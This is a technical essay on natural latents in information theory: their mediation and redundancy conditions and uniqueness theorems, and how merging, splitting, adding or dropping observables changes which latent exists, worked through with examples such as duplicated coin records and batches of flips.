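# How natural latents depend on the choice and grouping of observables

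## What a natural latent is and what must be fixed before one can be defined

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything several parts of a body of data have in common, and that an observer can work out from any one of those parts. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. For two chunks of the gas that are far apart, an observer who knows the temperature cannot predict the state of one chunk any better by learning the exact state of the molecules in the other, and measuring either chunk alone is enough to find the temperature. The word "latent" comes from statistics, where a latent variable is one that a modeller adds to the measured quantities to explain how they are related.

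In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) connect natural latents to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's worry that two theories can make exactly the same predictions but have quite different internal structures. If so, it is not obvious why people share concepts, why some scientific terms outlive the theories that introduced them, or whether a person and an AI system could mean the same thing by a word. Wentworth and Lorell propose natural latents as candidates for variables that carry over between such theories. However, the data must be divided into parts before a natural latent can be defined, and whether one exists, and which variable it is, depends on that division.

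### Entropy and independence

A random variable X, such as the result of a coin flip, is a quantity with a probability for each possible value. Its entropy, H(X), is the average number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to specify its value. The entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin, about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and 0 bits for a coin with two heads.

Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a friend's report of it. If the friend is always right, H(Y | X) is 0, so X determines Y. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, H(Y | X) is 0.47 bits. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. For the friend who is sometimes wrong, it is 0.53 bits. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent, as two unrelated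 flips are.

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Somebody draws a coin at random and flips it twice. The two flips are not independent, because heads on the first makes it more likely that the coin favors heads, and so that the second flip will also be heads. Their mutual information is about 0.32 bits. But once you know which coin was drawn, the first flip doesn't help predict the second. The flips are conditionally independent given the coin, or I(X₁; X₂ | coin) = 0.

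### Observables, latents and the two conditions

Suppose the data are the results of 2,000 coin flips. We can treat them as 2,000 variables, or as two variables of 1,000 flips each, such as the first and second halves or the odd- and even-numbered flips. Each way of dividing all the data into separate observables is a partition. Its parts X₁, …, Xₙ are called blocks, and each block counts as a single variable however much data it contains. The choice of partition does not change the probability of any complete sequence of flips.

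*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines a latent over these observables as any conditional distribution P(Λ | X), that is, any rule for assigning probabilities to a further variable Λ given the data X. Λ may be the hidden cause of the data or a summary computed from them afterwards. A modeller may not adjust P(X), the distribution of the data, to suit the latent.

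The latent mediates between the blocks when they are independent once one knows its value:

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ | Λ = λ) = P(X₁ = x₁ | Λ = λ) × … × P(Xₙ = xₙ | Λ = λ).

In practice, the blocks are seldom exactly independent given Λ, so we need to measure how far they are from independence. Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to describe data from one distribution with a code designed for another. Here the data come from P(X, Λ), and the code is designed for the distribution in which the blocks are independent given Λ. With two blocks, the divergence reduces to I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the dependence that remains between them given Λ. We call the divergence the mediation error, m.

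The latent is redundant when each block by itself determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ) for some functions f₁, …, fₙ. The approximate version puts a ceiling on the uncertainty that any one block leaves:

H(Λ | Xⱼ) ≤ r for every block j.

This is strong redundancy, which I will call "redundancy" from here on. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* illustrates it with a bucket of water at equilibrium, where a thermometer in any part gives the temperature of the whole. Weak redundancy requires that the latent can still be determined when any single block is left out, so the ceiling applies to the entropy of Λ given all the blocks except Xⱼ. The standard example is a thousand rolls of a biased die, with one roll per block. No single roll reveals much about the bias, but 999 rolls give practically the same estimate as 1,000. With only two blocks, the strong and weak conditions are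 the same, because leaving out one block means determining the latent from the other alone.

A natural latent over a partition is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy over it. When the blocks are single flips, the coin from the bag satisfies mediation perfectly but fails redundancy, because one flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it was. If there are three flips, any two of them leave about 0.26 bits, which is better but still not good. Longer blocks reduce the uncertainty further.

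The older literature also uses a looser version of redundancy, in which each block must carry as much information about Λ as all the data together, but even all the data need not determine Λ. The temperature of the gas combined with the result of an unrelated coin flip would still pass, because neither a chunk of the gas nor the whole gas carries any information about the flip. The entropy version excludes this latent. In August 2026 Lorell proved a limit on the difference between the two versions for two observables with finitely many values. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* shows that if some latent meets the looser conditions with a given total error, then some function of the data meets the strict ones with a total error at most a constant times as large. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The constant was 1,771 at first,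 and contributors have since reduced it to 96 and proved a version for any number of observables. The best possible constant is at least 1.948, and Lorell's numerical tests suggest that it is near 2. A factor of 96 is too large for the bound to be of much practical use.

### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem concerns two latents over the same blocks. One of them, M, mediates. The other, R, is redundant. Then M determines R.

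*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post of July 2024, has a helpful picture for the case of two blocks. M is like a pipe between X₁ and X₂, and information can pass from one to the other only through it. R is present in full at both ends, so it must have gone through the pipe, and anyone who inspects the pipe can read R there.

The picture turns into a proof without much trouble. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, while *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* recasts it in terms of entropy and mutual information. In those terms one can argue as follows. Split the uncertainty about R that remains after one knows M into a part that X₁ would remove and a part that it would not:

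H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁).

The last term is at most H(R | X₁), and so at most r. As for I(R; X₁ | M), recall that X₂ nearly determines R. So X₁ can be informative about R only by being informative about X₂, or about whatever small part of R is missing from X₂. That gives

I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₂) ≤ m + r.

Adding the pieces gives H(R | M) ≤ m + 2r, where m is the mediation error and r is the redundancy error. When both errors are zero, R is a function of M.

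Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical case. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median result (whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so m = 0. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because the first batch determines it completely and the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins so close to fair that the majority could go either way. A thousand flips locate the bias to within roughly 0.03, so such coins make up about 6% of the possibilities, and for them the uncertainty is about one bit. The theorem then guarantees that the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about Carol's median. Keeping the two redundancy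 errors separate lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero.

Let Λ be a natural latent. Every mediator determines Λ because Λ is redundant, so Λ is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable, since as a mediator it determines all the others. If Λ′ is another natural latent over the same partition, the two determine each other, so they carry the same information and differ at most in how their values are labeled, as a temperature in Celsius differs from one in Fahrenheit. In the approximate case, neither leaves more uncertainty about the other than the bound allows. People speak of *the* natural latent in this sense.

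The proof works only if M mediates and R is redundant over the same partition. The step from R to M uses I(X₁; X₂ | M), which is small only if the blocks from which one reads R are the blocks that M makes independent. If the two partitions differ, nothing follows about how M and R are related.

### When an exact natural latent exists

Many distributions have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent over two blocks exists if and only if the blocks are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. That value is then the latent. A deterministic constraint means that some feature of one block equals some feature of the other, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), with probability 1. The redundancy condition requires such a constraint, and the mediation condition requires the blocks to be independent given its value.

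Suppose a dealer chooses at random between the 26 red cards and the 26 black ones, deals Ann a card from the chosen half, puts it back, shuffles, and deals Ben a card from the same half. Each player can see the colour, and the two cards are independent given the colour, so colour is an exact natural latent over the two cards. If the dealer does not put Ann's card back, both players can still see the colour, but their cards are slightly dependent given it, because Ben cannot hold the card that Ann holds. The remaining dependence is log₂(26/25), or about 0.057 bits. Colour is then only an approximate natural latent, with a small mediation error and no redundancy error, and no other variable is an exact natural latent.

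For a pair of variables, only one candidate needs checking, and information theorists have long known how to find it. Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014) describe the construction in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*. The possible values of X₁ go in one column and those of X₂ in another, with a line between any two values that can occur together. The lines join the values into connected pieces, and the label of the piece that contains the observed values is called the common part of the two variables. Any feature that can be computed with certainty from either variable alone must be constant on each piece, so the common part contains every such feature. The candidate passes if X₁ and X₂ are independent given this label. In the dealer's second game, the lines link all the red cards together and all the black cards together, so colour is the whole common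 part, but X₁ and X₂ are not independent given colour.

Wang and colleagues needed this condition for a problem in cryptography. A distribution satisfies it exactly when two parties can jointly sample from the distribution using only ordinary communication, without either learning more than their own result implies. Wang and colleagues also list equivalent forms of the condition, one of which uses two older measures of what variables share. Peter Gács and János Körner's measure is the entropy of the common part, and Aaron Wyner's is the least information that any exact mediator can carry about the pair. Mutual information always lies between these two measures, and an exact natural latent exists if and only if all three are equal.

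A small change in the distribution can make the common part and the mutual information differ. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* gives the example of a fair bit and a copy of it. With a perfect copy, the common part and the mutual information are both 1 bit. If the copy is replaced by an unrelated fair bit one time in a hundred, every combination of values becomes possible. The drawing that links values which can occur together then becomes a single connected piece, and the common part drops to zero, although the mutual information is still 0.955 bits. The only exactly redundant latent left is a constant. A constant is redundant over any partition, but it mediates only if the blocks are independent, and these are not.

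Real measurements contain noise, so anything of interest in applications will be an approximate natural latent. The two errors then pull against each other. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives an identity that holds for every latent over every pair of blocks, with redundancy in its looser form:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The left side contains the two redundancy errors. The right side contains the mediation error plus the amount by which the latent's information about the data exceeds the information the blocks share. A latent that explains all the dependence between the blocks will usually contain something that cannot be recovered from a single block. For two Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with a correlation just short of 1, the best exact mediator leaves a redundancy error of almost half a bit for each variable. Allowing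 some mediation error as well as some redundancy error can reduce the larger of the two to about a fifth of a bit, but no further. Close agreement between two blocks therefore does not guarantee a good natural latent between them.

### Alice, Bob and the shared partition

The result that Wentworth and Lorell most want is about translation between models. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models assign the same distribution P(X₁, X₂) to two observables, but their latents may be entirely different. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, for example, Alice treats a string of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large, messy neural network. They may also disagree about other parts of the world. Each uses a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, as one would expect of a model meant to explain how the two are related.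 The question is when Alice can be certain, without looking inside Bob's model, that her latent is a function of his.

Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers if and only if hers is natural over X₁ and X₂. If hers is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's mediates, so his determines hers by the theorem about mediators. For the converse, X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. The same holds for X₂, so Bob could have chosen either as his latent. Alice's guarantee must cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is what redundancy means. Her latent is also required to mediate, because otherwise she could offer a constant, which is a function of any latent Bob might have but conveys nothing useful.

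In the example, let X₁ be the first hundred numbers and X₂ the next hundred. If an investigator finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between X₁ and X₂, those activations must approximately encode the bias of Alice's die, perhaps along with much else. If the activations can instead be estimated from either hundred alone, all the information in them must also be in the bias, though they might record only part of it, such as how often a 1 or a 2 comes up. Activations with both properties contain approximately the same information as the bias.

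The guarantee tolerates error in mediation and redundancy, with the same bound as before. It has no similar tolerance for its other two premises, which are that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the two observables and that both agents use the same two observables. Wentworth and Lorell call the second premise crucial. It requires Alice and Bob to agree on at least one way of dividing the data. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the pieces as separated in space or time, though the mathematics does not require this.

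This is a substantial assumption, because Alice and Bob can agree on every prediction without sharing a partition. They could assign the same probability to every possible sequence of 2,000 flips while she divides the sequence into an earlier and a later half and he divides it into odd-numbered and even-numbered flips. The theorem depends on the partition, which determines both which latents Bob may use, since his must mediate between the blocks, and what Alice's latent must satisfy to be redundant. Leaving the data undivided does not avoid the choice. With everything in a single block, mediation holds trivially and every function of the data is redundant, so every such function would count as natural and uniqueness would be lost.

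A variable is a natural latent only relative to a distribution and a partition, so a complete claim must specify both. Evidence about the world can correct the distribution. Once the distribution and the partition are fixed, the two conditions pick out the latent, if there is one. Neither condition helps to choose the partition, so it must be chosen some other way.

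## Merging, splitting, adding and dropping observables

A four-bit example shows how much the choice of partition can matter. Let A and B be independent fair bits, such as the results of two coin flips. A clerk writes each result down twice, which gives four records, X₁ = X₂ = A and X₃ = X₄ = B. The records read 0000, 0011, 1100 or 1111, each with probability 1/4, so their joint entropy is 2 bits. This distribution is fixed, and the only remaining choice is how to group the records into observables.

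### Four records, fifteen partitions

There are 15 ways to divide four records into blocks. In the table, a slash separates the blocks, so 13/24 is the partition with X₁ and X₃ in one block and X₂ and X₄ in the other. The second column lists what each block contains, ignoring repeats within a block.

| Partition | Contents of the blocks | Natural latent, strong redundancy | Natural latent, weak redundancy |
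|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | (A, B) | every function of the data | constant |
| 1/234 | A; (A, B) | A | A |
| 2/134 | A; (A, B) | A | A |
| 3/124 | B; (A, B) | B | B |
| 4/123 | B; (A, B) | B | B |
| 12/34 | A; B | constant | constant |
| 13/24 | (A, B); (A, B) | (A, B) | (A, B) |
| 14/23 | (A, B); (A, B) | (A, B) | (A, B) |
| 12/3/4 | A; B; B | none | B |
| 34/1/2 | B; A; A | none | A |
| 13/2/4 | (A, B); A; B | none | (A, B) |
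| 14/2/3 | (A, B); A; B | none | (A, B) |
| 23/1/4 | (A, B); A; B | none | (A, B) |
| 24/1/3 | (A, B); A; B | none | (A, B) |
| 1/2/3/4 | A; A; B; B | none | (A, B) |

For two blocks, it is enough to find the common part, which is everything one can compute from either block alone, and check whether the blocks are independent given it. In 1/234, both blocks contain A but only the larger one contains B, so the common part is A. Given A, the small block is fully determined and therefore independent of the large one, so A is natural. In 13/24, each block contains both bits, so the natural latent is the pair (A, B). In 12/34, the blocks are independent, so the constant latent is natural.

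The other rows follow from a rule that holds for any data made up of copies of independent bits. A latent with strong redundancy can depend only on bits that have a copy in every block. A mediator must contain every bit that has copies in two or more blocks, because two copies of an unknown bit are not independent. So a strong natural latent exists exactly when each bit appears either in all the blocks or in just one. This condition always holds with two blocks. In this example it never holds with three or four, because each bit has only two copies and at least one bit has them in separate blocks.

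Any bit with copies in at least two blocks has weak redundancy, because a copy remains whichever block is left out. These are also the bits a mediator must contain, so all 14 partitions with two or more blocks have a weak natural latent. With a single block, every function of the data has strong redundancy, but only the constant has weak redundancy, because leaving out that block leaves no data.

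Even among the two-block partitions, where the two versions of redundancy coincide, the natural latent can be A, B, both or nothing. The two halves of the data share nothing when the records are divided as 12/34 and everything when they are divided as 13/24, even though the probability of every possible set of records is the same in both cases.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) criticized Wentworth's earlier work, pointing out that every definition of a natural abstraction proposed up to then relied on some division of the system into variables. Reasonable divisions can give different answers, because copying a variable, or combining several into one, can completely change what information is redundant. Chan, Lang and Jenner call these examples trivial and find a change of coordinates more interesting. But the trivial cases deserve a closer look, because under strong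 redundancy, merging and splitting can change a natural latent in only a few ways.

### Why merging preserves a strong natural latent

For a latent Λ over a given partition, the mediation error is the sum of the entropies of the separate blocks given Λ, minus the entropy of all the data given Λ:

m = H(X₁ | Λ) + … + H(Xₙ | Λ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ).

Suppose we merge two blocks, Y and Z. The joint entropy stays the same, and so do the terms for the other blocks. The only change is that H(Y, Z | Λ) replaces H(Y | Λ) + H(Z | Λ), so

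m before − m after = I(Y; Z | Λ).

Merging cannot increase the mediation error, because mutual information is never negative. Blocks that were independent given Λ remain so after any merger. Xu, Liu and Chen (2013) use a case of this in *Wyner's Common Information*. If N variables are independent given W, then any group of them is independent of the group of all the others given W.

Without Λ, the same expression is the total correlation of the blocks, a standard measure of overall dependence among variables. Total correlation obeys a chain rule. When variables are split into two groups, their total correlation is the sum of the total correlations within each group and the mutual information between the groups. *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2020) proves this two-group case. The general version goes back to Watanabe in 1960, and *The Design of Global Correlation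 Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) restates it. If one divides the variables into groups, then into smaller groups, and so on down to single variables, the correlations at all the divisions add up to the total correlation of all the variables, however the divisions are made.

The clerk's four records have a total correlation of 2 bits, because their separate entropies add up to 4 bits and their joint entropy is 2 bits. If we put records 1 and 2 in one block and records 3 and 4 in another, the blocks have no mutual information and each contains 1 bit of correlation. If we instead pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, all 2 bits lie between the blocks. The partition doesn't change the total, but it determines how much of it a latent over the two blocks must explain, because the latent has to explain only the dependence between blocks.

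Merging also preserves strong redundancy. If Y alone determines Λ, then so do Y and Z together, and H(Λ | Y, Z) is never larger than H(Λ | Y) or H(Λ | Z). A strong natural latent therefore still satisfies both conditions after any merger. If at least two blocks remain, the old latent is the only natural latent over the new partition, up to relabelling. Neither error can increase, so an approximate strong natural latent remains at least as good.

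Merging reduces the number of places from which one can read the latent. *The Locality Gap* (Churilov, 2026) describes how this affects the work needed to erase a set of records. A controller that can handle only one block of records at a time cannot exploit the correlations between blocks, so it must do more work than one that can handle all the records together. The extra work is proportional to the total correlation of the blocks. Merging blocks Y and Z reduces it by an amount proportional to I(Y; Z), or to I(Y; Z | X) if the controller already knows the event X that the records describe. For 24 perfect records of one fair bit, the bit is the natural latent whether every record is its own block or the records are in four blocks of six, but the extra work is 23 times the minimum work of erasing a bit in the first case and three times that minimum in the second.

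The merging rule also lets Alice and Bob use different partitions, as long as some partition finer than both has a natural latent. In the previous section, Alice divided 2,000 coin flips into an earlier and a later half, and Bob divided them into odd-numbered and even-numbered flips. Making both cuts gives four blocks of 500 flips each. Suppose the coin came from the bag of two oppositely biased coins. Any 500 flips reveal which coin it was with almost no chance of error, and the four blocks are independent given the coin, so the coin is natural over the blocks to an excellent approximation. Alice's and Bob's partitions can each be formed by merging these blocks, so the coin is natural over both. Any latent that mediates over Bob's partition must then determine Alice's natural latent.

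### When two partitions have different natural latents

A refinement of a partition is a partition obtained by splitting its blocks. If two partitions, each with at least two blocks, have different strong natural latents, then no common refinement of them has a strong natural latent. Suppose one did, and call its latent Λ. Merging blocks of the refinement recovers either original partition, so Λ would be the strong natural latent over both, which contradicts the assumption that their latents differ.

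Every "none" in the table follows from this rule and the two-block rows. Merging two blocks of 13/2/4 can produce 123/4, 134/2 or 13/24, whose natural latents are B, A and (A, B). Any two of these rule out a natural latent over 13/2/4. The partition 12/3/4 has none because it can become 12/34, whose natural latent is the constant, or 123/4, whose natural latent is B. The partition into four single records refines all the others, so it has no natural latent either.

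Under strong redundancy, a finer division cannot settle such disagreements by showing that A and B are two views of a deeper latent over the single records. The pair (A, B) contains both and mediates between the single records, but it is not strongly redundant because no single record determines it.

Over three or more blocks, an exact strong natural latent exists if and only if all the partitions that separate one block from the rest have the same natural latent. The merging rule proves the forward direction. For the converse, suppose Λ is natural over each of these partitions. Then every block alone determines Λ, which gives redundancy. Given Λ, X₁ is independent of all the other blocks together, X₂ is independent of those after it, and so on. By the chain rule, the mediation error is the sum of these dependences, all of which are zero, so Λ mediates.

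One can look for an exact natural latent over many blocks by applying the test for pairs of variables once for each block and comparing the results. For the clerk's single records, the results are A, A, B and B. These differ, so no such latent exists, and one need not check the other partitions.

### Weak redundancy under merging

Weak redundancy requires that Λ be recoverable when any one block is missing. If Y and Z are merged, they go missing together, which leaves less data from which to recover Λ. Merging therefore makes weak redundancy harder to satisfy, although it makes mediation and strong redundancy easier.

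Over the four single records, the weak natural latent is the 2-bit variable (A, B), because any three records contain at least one copy of each bit. If we merge X₁ and X₂, both copies of A are in the same block. Leaving out that block removes A, so the weak natural latent over 12/3/4 is only B. If we then merge X₃ and X₄, B is lost for the same reason, and the weak natural latent over 12/34 is a constant.

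An exact weak natural latent is still unique over any given partition. Suppose M mediates between the blocks and R has weak redundancy. Once we fix M, the blocks are independent, so every combination of their remaining possible values can occur. Changing any one block alone cannot change R, because the other blocks determine R. We can therefore go from any combination to any other by changing one block at a time, without changing R, so R is a function of M.

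If Λ is the weak natural latent over a fine partition, it still mediates after some blocks are merged. So if the coarser partition also has a weak natural latent, Λ must determine it. Merging can therefore remove information from a weak natural latent but never add any. In the clerk's example, it removes exactly the information that the merged blocks shared only with each other.

Two partitions with different weak natural latents can therefore have a common refinement whose weak natural latent contains both. For example, the partition 1/234 has A, 3/124 has B, and the single records have (A, B). Under weak redundancy, every partition of the clerk's records has a natural latent, and the one over the single records contains those over the coarser partitions. This may be a reason to prefer weak redundancy, but the latent over the single records does not carry over to someone who uses coarser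 blocks. Suppose Alice uses (A, B) as her latent over the single records, and Bob wants to explain only the relation between the blocks of 12/34. Those blocks are independent, so Bob can use a constant as his latent, which gives him no information about (A, B). If Alice had a strong natural latent over the single records, any latent Bob could use over a merged version with at least two blocks would determine it.

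Neither version seems quite right for ordinary concepts. In the comments on a post about them, Wentworth and Lorell say that strong redundancy over very small parts is too strict for most everyday abstractions, while weak redundancy, which allows for the loss of only one part, is too weak. One could instead require that the latent be recoverable after the loss of any tenth of the records, say, or any half. But any such requirement must still specify which records can be lost together, and in the clerk's example that choice alone determines whether (A, B) passes.

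### Splitting a block

Splitting a block reverses a merge, so any strong natural latent over the finer partition is also natural over the coarser one. Splitting therefore cannot create a strong natural latent where there was none. If a partition with at least two blocks already has one, splitting a block either keeps that latent or leaves the partition with none. The first cut into two blocks is an exception, because strong natural latents over undivided data are not unique.

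Splitting an observable can destroy a natural latent. Let X₁ = (A, U) and X₂ = (A, V), where A, U and V are independent bits. The natural latent is A. Splitting X₁ into its two parts gives the blocks A, U and (A, V). The bit A still mediates, but U carries no information about it, so strong redundancy fails. Only the constant has strong redundancy over all three blocks, and it does not mediate, because the blocks A and (A, V) are dependent. The new partition therefore has no natural latent, even though the split did not change A or its relation to the rest of the data.

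A split can also cause mediation to fail. Suppose X₁ contains two copies of (A, U), and we put each copy in its own block. All three blocks determine A, so A stays redundant. But the two new blocks still share U given A, so A no longer mediates, and again there is no strong natural latent.

This could easily happen with real measurements. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) describes brain scans of several people who press a button whenever a checkerboard pattern appears on a screen. Each person's recording mixes a response to the task, which is shared across people, with spontaneous activity specific to that person. With one block per person, the shared response is a plausible candidate for an approximate natural latent. If an analyst split one person's recording into two brain regions, any spontaneous activity that spanned both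 regions would create a dependence between the two new blocks. That dependence would remain after conditioning on the shared response, so mediation would fail, even if the response could still be recovered perfectly from each region alone.

Under weak redundancy, A remains the natural latent after (A, U) is split into A and U, because one can still recover A from the other blocks when any one block is missing. But if X₁ contains two copies of (A, U) and each copy becomes a separate block, the weak natural latent grows from A to (A, U), because the noise U now has copies in two different blocks.

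A strong natural latent survives a split only if each new piece determines the latent and the pieces are independent given the latent. Large blocks can often be split this way, but eventually the pieces become too small to determine the latent.

### Adding an observable, or a copy of one

New data can enter as a separate observable or as part of an existing block, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose Λ is the strong natural latent over some observables, and we add a separate observable Z. Λ remains natural only if Z determines Λ and is independent of the other observables given Λ. Otherwise the enlarged set has no strong natural latent, because any such latent would also be natural over the original observables and therefore equivalent to Λ.

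Adding even irrelevant data can destroy a latent in this way. Suppose we add an unrelated coin flip as a third observable alongside X₁ = (A, U) and X₂ = (A, V). The flip does not determine A, so A is no longer redundant in the strong sense, and the three observables have no natural latent. If we instead group the flip with X₁, A is still natural, because the flip is more noise like U.

Adding observables can make the two conditions in the definition of a natural latent harder to satisfy together. It never increases Gács and Körner's measure, the entropy of the common part, because anything one can compute from each observable in the larger set can also be computed from each in the smaller set. Xu and colleagues prove that it also never decreases Wyner's measure, the least information that a mediator can carry. Anything that makes all the variables independent also makes every subset of them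 independent, so a smaller set never needs a mediator that carries more information. An exact strong natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal.

For the clerk's first two records, X₁ and X₂, both measures are 1 bit. When we add X₃, the common part drops to zero, but the smallest mediator is still 1 bit because it must carry A. Adding X₄ leaves the common part at zero and raises the smallest mediator to 2 bits. Xu and colleagues give general limits on the smallest mediator. It carries at least as much information as any group of variables shares with the rest, and at most the joint entropy of all the variables except one. For the four records, both limits are 2 bits, which confirms the size of the smallest mediator.

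By contrast, adding data to an existing block can leave the natural latent unchanged, enlarge it or leave the data with no natural latent, but it cannot make the latent smaller. Suppose X₂ becomes (X₂, Z) and X₁ stays the same. Any natural latent over the new pair mediates between X₁ and (X₂, Z), and so also between X₁ and X₂, which means it must determine the old natural latent. For example, the natural latent of X₁ = (A, U) and X₂ = (A, V) is A. If Z is a copy of U, the latent grows to (A, U). If Z agrees with U only 99% of the time, there is no exact natural latent, because the two blocks are still dependent given A, and no variable that each block determines on its own removes that dependence.

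An exact copy of an observable adds no information, since the joint entropy stays the same, but it can still change the natural latent. Suppose we add X₃ = X₁ as a separate observable. Two copies of the same variable are independent given Λ only if Λ leaves no uncertainty about them:

I(X₁; X₃ | Λ) = H(X₁ | Λ) = 0.

Every mediator must now contain all of X₁, including any part private to it. For a strong natural latent, redundancy also requires Λ to be a function of X₁, so Λ must equal X₁ up to relabelling. Every other observable would then have to determine X₁ completely.

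When X₁ = (A, U) and X₂ = (A, V), the natural latent depends on where we put a copy of X₁, even though the copy adds no information about the underlying events. If the copy goes in the same block as X₁, the natural latent is still A. If it goes in the same block as X₂, the natural latent becomes (A, U). If the copy is a block of its own, there is no strong natural latent, because X₂ does not determine U, but the weak natural latent is (A, U).

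Deleting exact copies before looking for a natural latent would deal with files that somebody had accidentally saved twice, but it can also delete the latent, because redundancy depends partly on the same information appearing in several places. In the clerk's data, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁ and X₄ is an exact copy of X₃. Deleting the copies leaves two independent bits, whose only natural latent is the constant. The joint distribution is the same whether two identical records come from two people who each saw the coin or from one person who saved a record twice, so telling these cases apart requires knowing how the records came about.

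### Dropping observables, and one latent for each group

A strong natural latent remains one after an observable is dropped, as long as at least two observables are left. Each remaining observable still determines the latent, and the remaining observables are still independent given it. The proof in *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* covers this case because it applies to a mediator and a redundant latent over any two separate groups of observables, even if those groups leave out some of the data. So if a strong natural latent exists over a hundred observables, any two of them are enough to identify it.

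Going the other way can fail. Let A, B and C be independent fair bits, and let

X₁ = (A, B), X₂ = (B, C), X₃ = (C, A).

Each pair has an exact natural latent: B for X₁ and X₂, C for X₂ and X₃, and A for X₁ and X₃. A strong natural latent for all three observables would have to be the natural latent for every pair, and so the same as A, B and C at once. No such latent exists, because A, B and C are independent bits.

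Merging two of the observables changes the natural latent again. Over X₁ and the block (X₂, X₃), the natural latent is (A, B), because the block contains all three bits and so determines X₁. The other two mergers give (B, C) and (C, A). Three observables with a joint entropy of 3 bits thus produce six different natural latents, depending on which one we drop or which two we merge.

A set of observables may have no natural latent even if all its pairs have the same one. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Any two of the variables are independent, so the natural latent of every pair is the constant. But any two determine the third, so the three are not mutually independent, and the constant does not mediate. No other latent has strong redundancy, because no nonconstant variable is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Comparing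 pairs therefore cannot reliably replace the earlier test, which compared each block with all the rest. That test gives three different natural latents, X₁, X₂ and X₃, which correctly shows that the whole set has none.

When different groups of observables share different things, one response is to look for several latents instead of one. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows a separate latent for every group of observables, though many of these latents may be constant. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, a March 2026 post, explains how the two theories are related. In the ideal case, any single observable in a group determines that group's latent, and one can reconstruct each observable from the latents of all the groups it belongs to. The three pairs fit this scheme exactly, with latent B for X₁ and X₂, C for X₂ and X₃, and A for X₁ and X₃.

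Collecting all the latents that belong to more than one observable gives a weak natural latent, here (A, B, C). The post proves this for any selection of the observables and shows that it also holds approximately. A strong natural latent over a selection exists when anything shared by two or more of its observables is shared by all of them. Condensation can therefore represent the overlaps among X₁, X₂ and X₃ without combining them into one variable that each observable would have to determine.

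The post's main example, which is less artificial, has 36 points in a plane that fall into four clusters. The clusters all have roughly the same shape and form two groups, with the clusters in each group fairly close together. Points from the same cluster share information about its centre, which each of them locates fairly well. Points from different clusters in the same group share the rough location of the group, and points from different groups share only the shape of the clusters. Somebody who dropped all the points outside one cluster and then looked for a natural latent would probably find that cluster's centre. If they instead kept one point from each cluster, they would have no reason to find it.

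Condensation still starts from a list of observables. For the clerk's single records, it assigns A to the group X₁ and X₂, and B to the group X₃ and X₄. If the observables are the two blocks of 13/24, it assigns (A, B) to both blocks. If they are the two blocks of 12/34, it assigns A to the first block alone and B to the second alone, so the blocks share no latent.

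## How large the blocks must be: coins, magnets, gases and dogs

The clerk's records are exact copies, so each one reveals a bit either completely or not at all. Most real measurements reveal only a little about the underlying variable. Merging them into blocks can create an approximate natural latent, because a large block may determine a latent that none of its parts determines. The required block size varies from case to case, and sometimes size alone isn't enough.

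### Batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell point out that two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent, because two flips are too few to identify the bias. Adding a third flip doesn't help. Any latent with strong redundancy must be a function of the first flip, so it is either a constant or equivalent to that flip. The other two flips don't determine the first, and they are still dependent given the first. All three flips are independent given the bias, but no single flip is enough to identify it. With 1,000 flips split into two batches of 500, the batches are still independent given the bias, and either batch gives a good estimate of it.

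Suppose the bag now holds two coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that does so 70% of the time. Somebody draws one at random and flips it repeatedly. The flips are independent given the coin, so the coin mediates exactly for every partition of the flips into blocks. Only the redundancy error depends on the size of the blocks.

| Flips in the block | Uncertainty left about the coin, in bits |
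|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.781 |
| 3 | 0.695 |
| 5 | 0.553 |
| 10 | 0.322 |
| 50 | at most 0.013 |
| 500 | less than 10⁻¹⁸ |

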